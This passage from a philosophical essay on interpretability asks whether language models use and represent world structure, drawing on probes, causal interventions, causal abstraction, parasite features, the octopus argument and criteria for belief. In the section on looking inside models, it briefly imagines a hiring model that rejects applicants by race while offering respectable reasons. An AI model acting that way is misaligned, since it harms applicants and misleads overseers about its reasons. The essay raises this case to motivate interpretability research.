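Shea's account requires the model to be sensitive to the relation, and only the model that subtracts is. Shifting both coordinates by the same amount therefore doesn't change its answer. The last row uses 6 and 8, which belong to no town, because subtraction and the table always give the same answer for values that do, such as 5 and 9.

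A relation can affect the output only if some operation in the network computes it. The dot products in attention heads, which Mallory emphasises, are one such operation. For two tokens with activations h₁ and h₂, a head computes a score proportional to

(W_Q h₁) · (W_K h₂),

where W_Q and W_K are tables of weights set in training. The score controls how much information the head moves from one token to the other.

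A dot product doesn't always measure distance. The raw coordinates of A and B have a dot product of 3 and those of B and C have one of 15, although both pairs are 1 km apart. But suppose a network places the towns on a circular arc, with 10 degrees for each kilometre and every vector of length 1. The dot product is then 0.98 for any two towns 1 km apart, 0.94 for 2 km and 0.77 for 4 km, so a head could use it directly as a measure of distance. To test whether a particular head does this, a researcher can move one town along the arc while holding that head's scores at their original values. If the move no longer changes the model's answer, its effect depended on that head's comparison.

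### Othello boards and capital cities

Two experiments from 2023 were early tests of whether language models use the structure they represent. In one, Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. The training data didn't show the board, but probes could recover from the model's activations which squares held which discs. The team then edited the activations until the probes' output showed that one disc had changed colour. The model's predicted moves shifted to those that would be legal on the altered board, even for some positions that no legal game can reach.

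This was strong evidence that the model uses the edited activations, because the rules of Othello specify which moves should change. It was weaker evidence of structure, because the edits changed what was on a square, not the relations between squares. They left open whether relations between activations reflect the layout of the board.

Li and colleagues needed non-linear probes to read the board well, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites their work as a challenge to the common assumption that networks encode information linearly. Nanda and colleagues soon found that linear probes are enough if they classify each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move or the opponent, instead of by whether it is black or white. The encoding had looked complicated partly because Li and colleagues were probing for the wrong property.

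The other experiment, from *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), tested a relation. In word2vec, an older system that gives each word a fixed vector, subtracting "Poland" from "Warsaw" and adding "China" gives a vector close to the one for "Beijing". To look for something similar in GPT2-Medium, the researchers applied the model's final output step to its intermediate layers, which shows the highest-scoring word at each layer. When the model had to name the capital of Poland, that word was "Poland" at layer 18 and "Warsaw" after layer 19. The change came from a feed-forward network, a component that processes each token separately and adds its output, a vector o, to the activation.

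The team then replaced the feed-forward outputs in layers 18 to 23 with o while the model processed texts that gave no hint of capitals, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model would normally continue with "China", but the vector made "Beijing" the top prediction. Across all the countries, the correct capital rose from about tenth place to third on average and came top in 21.3% of cases. The edit had no real effect in about 37% of cases. Merullo and colleagues think this is because the model only weakly associated some countries with their capitals.

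So one vector leads from many countries to their capitals, and this relation between activations matches a relation in the world. The model steps from one activation to another rather than comparing the two, much as a child who is learning to count goes from each number word to the next. The evidence is limited, though. Overwriting the feed-forward outputs of six layers probably disturbed a lot besides the capital, so the edit is unlikely to meet Harding's control condition. The vector's success rate was 21.3%, so it is at most part of how the model recalls capitals. The effect on capitals was also smaller in GPT-J, a larger model, and the team did not find the mechanism in relations that are not one-to-one.

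Later work found similar vectors using other methods. In an example from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-J continues "When you think of Netherlands" with tulips, windmills and cheese. After the researchers add a vector for the task of naming capitals, it continues with Amsterdam instead.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, suggest that such arithmetic often fails because activations also contain irrelevant information, such as spelling. In Llama-2-7b, the results of calculations like "Athens − Greece + China" were nearest to the right word 47% of the time. When the team transformed the activations using the weights of 80 attention heads that copy word meanings, accuracy rose to 80%. On capitals, this was about as good as the model's own answers after five examples. They measured how often the results matched the right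 word but did not intervene on the model's activations, so they did not show that the model answers questions this way. But because the transformation comes from the model's own weights, it is better evidence of what the model can extract than a separately trained probe would be.

### Edits outside the normal range

An edit can create an activation that never occurs naturally, and the model's response to it may reveal little about how the model normally works. Suppose that part of an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 in practice, although later layers would produce a plural verb if it were 1. Something else must therefore determine whether the model's verbs are singular or plural.

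Suppose a researcher believes that the diagonal direction (1, 1) encodes grammatical number, and copies the value along this direction from a plural sentence into a singular one. This changes the singular sentence's coordinates from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The verb becomes plural, as the researcher predicted, even though the model normally uses neither coordinate to choose the verb.

Makelov and colleagues described this kind of "interpretability illusion" in 2024. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also reports a reply from Wu and colleagues, who argue that an edit can pass through directions that later layers ignore and still be faithful to the model, because a real representation may lie partly along such directions. Grant and colleagues similarly distinguish between harmless and harmful departures from the normal range.

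A sensible precaution is to compare edited activations with natural ones. In the example above, no real sentence produces (0, 1). But this conflicts with the test for relations, which needed coordinates that belong to no town. The conflict is less serious in a model that represents thousands of places, because most positions on its map are close to some real place. A researcher can make many different edits there without leaving the range of natural activations.

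### Backup pathways

A model may use something even if removing it has no effect, because language models can compensate for components that researchers remove. Suppose a model keeps two copies of each town's position and needs only one. Erasing either copy alone doesn't change the model's answers, but erasing both makes them wrong. Someone who tested one copy at a time would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither.

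Harding suggests checking how an edit changes each later layer's predictions, not just the final output. This could reveal an effect before a backup hides it, and would show where an edit outside the normal range starts to cause strange behaviour. Researchers can also remove the information from several layers and tokens at once, though larger edits are more likely to damage something else.

### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

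Some researchers use a framework called *causal abstraction* to test for a whole algorithm instead of one property. Under this framework, a network implements an algorithm if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effects as making the corresponding changes in the network.

Suppose an algorithm calculates the distance between two towns by finding their positions and subtracting one from the other. It answers "How far is A from B?" with 1 km and "How far is C from D?" with 2 km. Replacing B's position with D's while the algorithm answers the first question makes it compute the distance from A to D, which is 4 km. If the network implements this algorithm, making the same swap in its activations should also give 4 km. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps for which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

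Because a position may be spread over many units, researchers use a reversible mapping φ to rearrange the activation into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and then map the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with some entries taken from φ(h*)),

where h comes from the first question and h* from the other. In a method called distributed alignment search, they train φ to make the swaps succeed. This is risky, because a flexible enough φ can produce the desired answers whatever the network does.

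*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it if φ can be any reversible function. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has activations that lead to each possible output. An unrestricted φ can then distinguish which inputs a swap has combined and map the result to an activation that gives the required answer. Newman used similar freedom to show that any set of things can have any structure, and requiring the structure to survive interventions does not remove the problem.

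Experiments showed that such mappings can also be learned in practice. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The tested algorithm determines the order of the names and then picks the right one. With a non-linear φ, accuracy reached 100% on untrained models with random weights. The algorithm also fitted the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

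Two other results are more encouraging. When φ could only rotate the activations, its accuracy roughly followed the 410-million-parameter model's progress in training and came close to perfect only at the end. The non-linear mapping failed when the test sentences used different names from those used to train it. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs an assumption about how networks encode information, and that nobody yet has a principled way to balance a mapping's complexity against its accuracy.

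*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, which Harding co-wrote, accepts the theorem but draws a different conclusion. It grants that a network may implement every such algorithm in a minimal sense, but argues that an implementation explains behaviour well only if it helps to predict what the network will do in new cases. For example, a model that can judge whether a price in dollars falls within a range should also be able to do this for prices in Turkish lira, if it uses a general algorithm for comparing numbers. This is a good standard because a mapping that has only memorised the training cases will fail it.

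### Linear mappings can mislead too

Restricting φ to linear functions helps but does not solve the problem. In their work on parasite features, Sutter and colleagues searched Pythia-1b for the rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, which no competent English speaker follows. They found a linear mapping under which the model seemed to follow it. When they swapped in the value from a sentence about a woman, "are" became more likely after "The man next to the counter".

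The mapping had joined two unrelated directions, one that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that controls the verb. Sutter and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*. They proved that an invertible linear mapping can always create one if the inputs are well enough separated along one direction and the other direction reliably controls the output.

The team found a more worrying case when they tested how a model adds numbers, because the rule there was plausible. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens. A linear mapping seemed to find this "carry" in Llama-3.1-8B, since swapping it out changed the answer from 91 to 81. But when the team deleted the two dimensions the mapping used, the model's accuracy on such sums only fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. The model hardly needed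 the supposed carry, although the team acknowledges that a backup pathway could also explain the small drop.

One proposed way to spot parasites is to map how the output changes as the activation moves around the two dimensions. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, sentences with plural subjects already lie in the region that produces plural verbs. For the parasite features, normal inputs all lie in a region where the edit changes nothing, and only the swap moves the activation out of it.

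### How many explanations fit one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation of a network. They trained tiny networks on logical functions so that they could search for every possible explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

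They searched in two ways. Starting from the network, they found 85 circuits, parts of the network that each compute the function perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

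Larger networks made the problem worse. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions.

These counts probably overstate the problem for language models. Apart from the random noise that the team added, "exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to tell one algorithm from another. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two places as two conflicting explanations, but a network with a backup pathway might contain it twice. The finding that different algorithms pass the same test perfectly is harder to explain away. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*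 (2026) also notes that the mapping between a network and an algorithm is not unique. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026), agreement under interventions does not in general establish where in the network each variable is.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. One is to accept multiple explanations as long as each helps people predict or control the network. Another is to require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. A third is to judge explanations by several criteria together. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, since having one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

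The first response suits an engineer who only wants to change a model's behaviour. A claim about representation requires evidence that the model relies on this structure when nobody is intervening, not merely that the structure can be used to control it.

### A stricter test for the French towns

The claim about French towns has an advantage over these searches for algorithms because the researcher fits the probe Wh + b to the towns' actual positions, without using the model's answers, and can then keep it fixed. If edits based on this probe change the answers as predicted, that success is not a result of training the probe to produce it.

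To move a town by Δy on the probe's map, the smallest possible change to its activation is

Δh = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹Δy.

Suppose the model correctly answers that Grenoble is closer to Lyon than Dijon is. Grenoble is about 94 km from Lyon, and Dijon is about 174 km from it. The researcher moves Grenoble steadily away from Lyon on the probe's map. If the model compares distances on this map, its answer should switch to Dijon when Grenoble is about 174 km away, allowing for errors in the map. A switch at 100 km or 400 km would be evidence that it doesn't.

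Moving all three towns by the same amount should not change the answer, and neither should changes of the same size in random directions. The researcher should repeat the test with towns not used to fit the probe, and choose new positions close to real places so that the activations stay within their normal range. Erasing the two coordinates should make the model worse at comparing distances but not at unrelated tasks, such as spelling the towns' names. If the edits work but the erasure doesn't make the model worse at comparing distances, the researcher may have found a way to steer the model's answers that the model doesn't use.

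## Deciding whether a language model's structure stands for the world or for text

Suppose the edits to the French towns work, so that moving Grenoble on the probe's map changes the model's answers as predicted. The model then uses a structure that matches France, but the same structure may also match patterns in the text the model learned from, because people write about neighbouring places together and in similar words. *World Properties without World Models* found such patterns in GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words it occurs with. Vectors for eastern place names were closer to those for British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", while vectors for western place names were closer to those for words connected with American universities. None of these words gives a longitude, but a model could build a rough map from many such associations.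 It would then be unclear whether the map stands for the places or for the associations.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which involves something outside language.

In a thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

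The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that in response to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus must fail, because it cannot connect "bear" or "stick" with anything. When they gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, a similar request, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

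Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, so the octopus's failure no longer seems a good guide to how models behave. But giving good advice doesn't show what a model's internal states are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) treats the octopus as raising the narrower question of whether its messages have any meaning of their own or only what A reads into them. Similarly, the map in the activations might be about France, or researchers might merely be able to read it that way.

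Bender and Koller also describe a model that learns from English text and from a large collection of photographs, with nothing connecting the two. They think it would be absurd to expect this model to answer a question about how many dogs in a photograph are jumping, because its training never linked the word "dog" to photographs of dogs.

### Søgaard's reply

Anders Søgaard replied in 2023 that the structure of the text may be enough to link words to what they name. Suppose the octopus has worked out, from how four unfamiliar words are used, that they belong in a row with gaps in the ratio 1 : 1 : 2. Anyone who also has a map of the four towns on a road, at 0, 1, 2 and 4 km, can tell which word names which town, because the gaps match in only one direction. If the towns were at 0, 1, 2 and 3 km, the row would match in both directions, and each word could name either of two towns.

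Søgaard's example is a radio with a one-pixel camera. It learns from talk programmes which colour words people use in similar ways. If the similarities between the words have the same structure as the similarities between the colours, and that structure is not too symmetrical, the radio can match words to colours without being given any word-colour pairs.

Søgaard also compared the language model BERT-Large with an image recognition network. He fitted a linear mapping to some pairs of images and words, then tested it on new pairs. In about two thirds of cases, the right word was among the 100 nearest out of 79,059. This is far better than chance, but fitting the mapping required image-word pairs, and Bender and Koller's example rules these out. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) likewise takes linear alignment between text and image models as evidence that meaning does not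 require direct experience.

Even a perfect match found without any pairs would show only that someone with both the word geometry and the map can align them, and the octopus lacks the map. A structural correspondence must also contribute to a system's success before it can ground content. Williams therefore thinks structuralists face their own version of the octopus problem, because it is hard to see how a match with anything other than text could help a model succeed at tasks that begin and end with text.

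### What counts as success

Before testing whether a match contributes to success, a researcher has to define success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. Few people have heard the news, so most still write that the capital is Warsaw, and the model, which nobody has retrained, still answers "Warsaw". That answer now fails if the model's task is to name the capital, but it still succeeds if the task is to give the most likely next word.

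Williams chooses between these descriptions as Shea would, by looking at the system's history. For a language model, that means its training.

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token correctly, so it doesn't penalize a likely continuation for being false. Williams concludes that a model with only this training has the task of producing likely text.

Training on human feedback, by contrast, can make getting facts right one of the model's tasks. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network to predict which response people prefer, then use its scores to adjust the model further. If people reject a response because it is false, its falsehood is part of the reason the model stops giving such responses.

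Reviewers' mistakes complicate this. Reviewers who had not heard about Kraków would reward "Warsaw", so feedback arguably selects for what reviewers believe rather than what is true. A defender of Williams can reply that the case resembles Shea's frog, whose task is catching flies even though it also snaps at other things. Likewise, reviewers mostly reward true answers, because they can check them or have learned the facts from reliable sources. This reply works well for capitals, but less well for subjects on which most reviewers share the same mistake.

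Knowing a model's task doesn't settle what its internal structure stands for. Williams points out that a pretrained model could use real geography to predict text. To continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might first work out the right capital and then shift its prediction away from it. Another pretrained model might do equally well using only associations between words. Training on feedback gives some extra reason to expect structures that track the world, but researchers still have to test for them.

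### Varying the two matches separately

Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would edit the activations at one layer in two ways, bringing their geometry closer to the real-world structure in one case and to the word statistics in the other. The edit that improves the match the model exploits should have the larger effect on the model's success.

To tell whether a language model's structure stands for the world or for text, researchers need cases in which the structures of the two differ. Williams suggests Australia and Nigeria, whose capitals are Canberra and Abuja but whose names probably occur more often with "Sydney" and "Lagos". In the language models that Merullo and colleagues studied, adding one vector to a country's activation often produced its capital. Researchers could shift Australia's activation so that adding this vector gives a result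 closer to Canberra, and then make a shift of the same size towards Sydney.

Suppose the unedited model continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30%, and that one edit raises the figure for Canberra to 85% while the other lowers it to 55%. The table scores these results in three ways. The first two scores are the average probability the model assigns to the word the writer used, in each of two invented collections of text. The third is the probability it assigns to the true answer, "Canberra".

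| Edit | Text in which 90% write "Canberra" | Text in which 40% write "Canberra" | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 46% | 70% |
| Towards Canberra | 78% | 43% | 85% |
| Towards Sydney | 54% | 49% | 55% |

In the second collection, the edit towards Canberra makes the model worse at predicting text but better at stating the truth. The same measurements could therefore support different conclusions about a pretrained model and one trained on feedback, as Williams accepts. The experiment therefore needs the right standard of success and, for a pretrained model, many kinds of sentence, including ones like "She flew to Australia and landed in", where Sydney may be the better guess.

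One further difficulty is that strengthening a match can supply the answer. Pushing the model's activation for Australia towards its activation for Canberra might make it output "Canberra" even if it normally finds capitals in some other way. Weakening each match is a useful check because, as Williams notes, weakening the one the model uses should harm its performance more than weakening the others.

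The other difficulty is deciding which word statistics to test. Sydney may occur with "Australia" more often than Canberra does, but Canberra probably follows "the capital of Australia is" more often. A sufficiently detailed description of the text could match the real capitals exactly, and then no edit could separate the two. So the experiment can show that a model relies on more than some particular pattern in text, but it cannot rule out every such pattern at once.

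### Moving cities inside a model

The closest work to this experiment that Williams found is by Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*. They trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from two fairly small models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then changed GPT-Neo's layer 12 activation for a city's name in 80 steps, moving the probe's estimate either towards the city's true location or away from it. After each edit, the model had to complete a sentence saying which country the city is in.

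Moving the activations towards the true locations raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving them away reduced it to almost zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to the best it could do, so better locations could add little.

They also trained a classifier to read a city's country from the model's last layer. When they moved Tokyo's activation towards Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and its score for Japan fell, but not by enough to change its answer. Random changes did not affect the classifier's accuracy.

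Williams gives two reasons why these results do not settle what the structure stands for. First, both models had only been pretrained, so on his account Chen and colleagues should have scored the models' answers by how likely they were as text, rather than against the cities' true countries. Second, they varied only the structure's match with real geography. To show that this is the match the models exploit, they would have had to compare it with others, such as a match with how often place names occur together.

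The second reason is more serious. Most writers put cities in the right countries, so the two ways of scoring would probably give similar results here. If geography and word associations largely agree, moving a city away from its true location also moves it away from its usual associations, and either change could explain the collapse.

A simpler explanation is also possible. Steps towards the true location get smaller or stop mattering once the probe's error is small, but steps away from it can keep pushing the activation outside its normal range. Chen and colleagues compared the steps with random changes for the classifier but not for the sentence task, so general damage could explain part of the collapse. The Tokyo result is harder to explain this way, because the scores shifted towards the right part of the world.

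Places that share a name would make a better test. Chen and colleagues' list includes London in Ontario, Canada, but most writing about "London" concerns the English city. A researcher could build one map from true coordinates and another from word associations, fit a probe to each, and move the activation for the Canadian city by equal amounts on both. *World Properties without World Models* similarly calls for tests on items whose names suggest the wrong location.

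### Maps and circles from word counts

Recent work shows how much geometry word counts can produce by themselves. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the observation that how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. In symbols,

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(distance between i and j),

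where P(i) is how often word i occurs, P(i, j) is how often i and j occur together, and C is a function of their distance. The inner products of word vectors trained on such counts are roughly log C, by the same relation as in Huh and colleagues' idealised case.

A simplified example with the four seasons shows why this gives a circle. Suppose the logarithm is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have these inner products, and they lie in order around a circle. For the months, Karkada and colleagues prove that the vectors consist of sine and cosine waves, and that the slowest and largest pair forms the circle. Years in history don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. Places form something like a curved sheet. The predicted shapes closely matched those in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and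 in large language models.

Karkada and colleagues deleted all the counts of months occurring with other months, and 1,000-dimensional vectors still put the months in the right order around a circle. (They left out May, which is also an ordinary verb.) Other words carry the same information, since "ski" occurs more often with "December" and "beach" more often with "August". Karkada and colleagues model this mathematically with a hidden variable, the time of year, that affects how often all these words occur.

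*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends this kind of explanation to hierarchies of concepts, which Karkada and colleagues had listed as unexplained.

These results weaken one common argument that a language model's structure stands for the world. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) took decodable maps and timelines as evidence that models learn more than superficial statistics. But if word counts alone produce the same shapes, finding those shapes in a model is little evidence that it has learned anything more.

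But they do not show that the structure stands for word counts. Month names have this pattern of counts because real seasons affect what people do and write about, so the circle carries information about the seasons as well as about the text. A structure's origin also doesn't determine what a model uses it for, and Karkada and colleagues think that models use this geometry in their computations. The circle's robustness does make Williams's experiment harder, because a researcher who changes only the associations between month names leaves the same pattern intact in the rest of the vocabulary.

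*World Properties without World Models* tested how well simple associations predict the coordinates of places in Gurnee and Tegmark's data. Averages of fixed word vectors accounted for about half of the variation in coordinates, compared with nearly 90% for activations from Llama-2-7B. Vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which do not confuse places that share a name, accounted for 79%, but their typical error was about 2,450 km, compared with 760 km for Llama-2-7B on the same places.

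Much of the model's advantage came from putting places in the right country. Within countries, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude. This matters for the claim about French towns, which concerns only distances within one country. Barenholtz, the paper's author, then removed everything in the activations that a linear model could predict from the country, and a new probe reached correlations of about 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing what the fixed word vectors could predict lowered these only to 0.46 and 0.39. So the activations contain some structure within countries that these vectors do not explain, which could come from a finer map or from richer patterns in text.

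*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) describes similar signals as grounded information about the real world, though it acknowledges that changes in grammar might explain some of the signal for time. The disagreement is about interpretation, so decoding more places or dates will not resolve it. Resolving it requires tests in which the structure of the world and the patterns in text predict different results.

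### Whether training history sets the right standard

One objection to Williams is that training history does not determine a model's success conditions. Suppose a model learns its map of France in pretraining, and a short period of training on human feedback then leaves that map unchanged. On Williams's account, a likely but false answer can now count as a failure, though it could not before. It seems odd that the standard for using the same map should change.

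Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the related mistake of inferring that, because developers trained a model to predict tokens, it does nothing else. A training objective explains how a system came about but does not fully describe what it does.

Williams has a good reply to the second point. He uses the objective to define success, not to list what a model can do, and he explicitly allows that a pretrained model might represent the world to predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein take a similar position. They grant that pretraining puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth, but argue that it can still be the kind of selection process that function-based theories of content require.

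The first point is harder to answer. Shea's account covers processes that maintain a disposition as well as those that create it. If feedback leaves the map unchanged because the map already leads to correct answers, its accuracy helps to explain why the model still has it. This is plausible if the feedback covered answers to geography questions. If reviewers judged only the tone of the answers, it isn't clear that their feedback has given the map any new task.

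The alternatives also have problems. Harding lets the researcher stipulate the task, which makes testing easier, but whether the answer "Warsaw" counts as a success then depends on who runs the test. Ruyant's norms of proper use would determine the task only if people agreed on whether looking up facts is a proper use.

A researcher can often postpone the choice by scoring the same edits both for likely text and for truth. If the real-world match has the larger effect on both scores, the dispute about training history does not affect the result. If the scores disagree, as in the second collection of text about Australia, the researcher needs to say which standard applies and why.

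### Models that see images or use tools

Williams limits the argument to models whose only contact with the world is through text, but many current models also take images as input or act through software. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn meaning from text combined with other data, such as photographs, to the extent that those data reflect what speakers intend to communicate. They also concede that a model trained on computer code could learn something about what programs do from tests that list inputs and expected outputs, if its developers had equipped it to interpret those tests.

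When a language model guides action, success depends on what happens in the world. Williams mentions SayCan, a robot controlled partly by a language model. When told about a spilled drink, it can find a sponge, take it to the spill and wipe it up. It fails if it goes to the wrong place, however likely its words were as text. A match between its internal map and the room can therefore contribute directly to its success.

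Models that use software tools are an intermediate case. An assistant that books a train succeeds only if it books the right one, but it interacts only with a website. Its internal structure might match the railway, or only the website's database. To tell which, researchers would need cases where the two differ, such as a cancelled train that the website still lists, and training in which the difference affected the model's success.

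Seeing or acting also grounds only some of a model's structures. A model that has learned from labelled photographs of dogs may still have learned where Lyon is entirely from text. Researchers could test whether the model can use other evidence by showing it an invented map with Lyon next to Brest and asking which towns on it are close together. Correct answers would show that the model can take positions from an image when they conflict with its usual associations, but not that its stored map of France stands for France. Williams's comparison would still be necessary for that stored map.

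## Criteria for calling an internal state a belief

To call an internal state a belief, a researcher has to show more than that it has content. Even if the map of France in a model's activations stands for real places, the model might not believe anything about them. People represent many things they don't believe. As Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant is mistaken, but someone who only imagines it is not. Beliefs also guide action. People who believe it is raining and want to stay dry take an umbrella.

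### Recovering beliefs from choices

Decision theorists infer people's beliefs from their choices. Someone who chooses a dollar if P is true over a dollar if Q is true presumably thinks P is more likely. Assigning a probability to that belief is harder, because choices also depend on desires. Someone might turn down a bet on rain because they doubt it will rain or because they don't care about the prize.

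In 1926, Ramsey found a way to separate a person's beliefs from their desires. His method first uses an event that the person considers exactly as likely as not, such as a coin landing heads, to measure their *utilities*, numbers for how much they value each outcome. Suppose a holiday has a utility of 1 and a book has a utility of 0. If the person is indifferent between a bicycle and a coin toss for the holiday or the book, the bicycle has a utility of 0.5. If they are indifferent between a concert ticket and a coin toss for the bicycle or the book, the ticket has a utility of 0.25.

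These utilities then reveal credences. Suppose the person would just as soon have the concert ticket as a bet that gives them the holiday if it rains tomorrow and the book if it doesn't. Their credence in rain, c, satisfies

0.25 = c × 1 + (1 − c) × 0,

so it is 0.25.

In 1954 Leonard Savage proved a *representation theorem*, which shows that choices obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility under some credences and utilities. One axiom is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Savage's axioms allow only one set of credences, while the utilities form an interval scale, so their zero point and unit are arbitrary. Despite its name, the theorem does not require anything inside the person to represent these numbers.

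Another approach is to ask for people's credences and pay them in a way that rewards honesty. One such payment uses the Brier score. Someone who reports a credence of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Suppose their real credence is 0.7. Reporting 0.7 pays $0.91 or $0.51, so they expect

0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = $0.79.

For someone whose credence in a claim is 0.7, reporting 0.9 pays $0.99 if the claim is true and $0.19 if it is false, for an expected $0.75. In general, reporting x when one's credence is c lowers the expected payoff by (x − c)² dollars, so an honest report has the highest expected payoff. Rules with this property are called strictly proper scoring rules.

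### Why look inside a model

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein argue that these methods do not carry over to language models. A representation theorem requires preferences, and it isn't clear that models have them. A model cannot receive a payment, and might not care about money even if it could. They also think that models' behaviour offers too little evidence, since models only output next-token probabilities, make no long-term plans and have no bodies.

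That last point is out of date, though the problem with payments remains. Models now work as agents that plan, run code and operate software, and they often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This gives researchers far more behaviour to learn from, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) has tested models' beliefs against their decisions.

Even when there is plenty of behavioural evidence, there are reasons to look inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job applicants and explains its recommendations. It might reject people because of their race while giving respectable reasons, and its explanations alone wouldn't reveal this. Researchers can also read and edit a model's activations and restart it as often as they like with no memory of earlier tests, which they can't do with people.

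The authors therefore propose searching for an *internal representation of truth*, a mechanism in the model that marks sentences as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses these marks to determine the output. They give four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. They leave open whether any model has a representation that meets all four, and think it would not be very useful to attribute beliefs to a model that doesn't.

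### Accuracy

The beliefs a probe reads from a model's activations should be mostly true on questions the model ought to know the answer to. If the probe gives credences, they should score well under a strictly proper scoring rule. This is required because true beliefs should help explain a model's success. If its supposed beliefs about geography were mostly false and it still answered geography questions well, something else would have to explain its answers. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this requirement to Donald Davidson's view that one can interpret a stranger's language only by assuming that the stranger is mostly right about obvious things.

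Accuracy also distinguishes beliefs from some other states. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applied the four criteria to representations of emotions and found no counterpart to accuracy, because there is no fact for an emotion to be correct about.

One could require beliefs to be reasonable rather than accurate, since a model trained on lies might reasonably believe falsehoods. Herrmann and Levinstein reject this as impractical because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should believe after reading most of the good text on the internet.

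Accuracy is not enough by itself, because it can only be tested on claims whose truth is settled, and many other properties coincide with truth on those claims. Examples are being easy to verify online and being something that most Westerners believe. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that separated true from false statements with high accuracy, but their data contained no negations. Herrmann and Levinstein, in earlier work, added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, where guessing would get about 50%. This happened even when they included other negated sentences in the training data.

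The probes may have been detecting something like how closely the words in a sentence are associated. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark found that the probability Llama-2-70B gave to statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" correlated with their truth at 0.85. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63. The model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country even after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that detects likely text would therefore appear to detect truth on the original statements but fail on the negated ones.

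### Coherence

A model's beliefs should also fit together. If its credence in P is 0.9, its credence in not-P should be about 0.1, and its credence in "P and Q" should be no more than 0.9. Rephrasing a sentence without changing its meaning shouldn't change the model's credence in it. The same probe should work on logical combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

Theories of rational belief generally require coherence, and Herrmann and Levinstein also give a practical reason to require it. If a probe gives very different results for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", nobody can say what the model believes about the cup.

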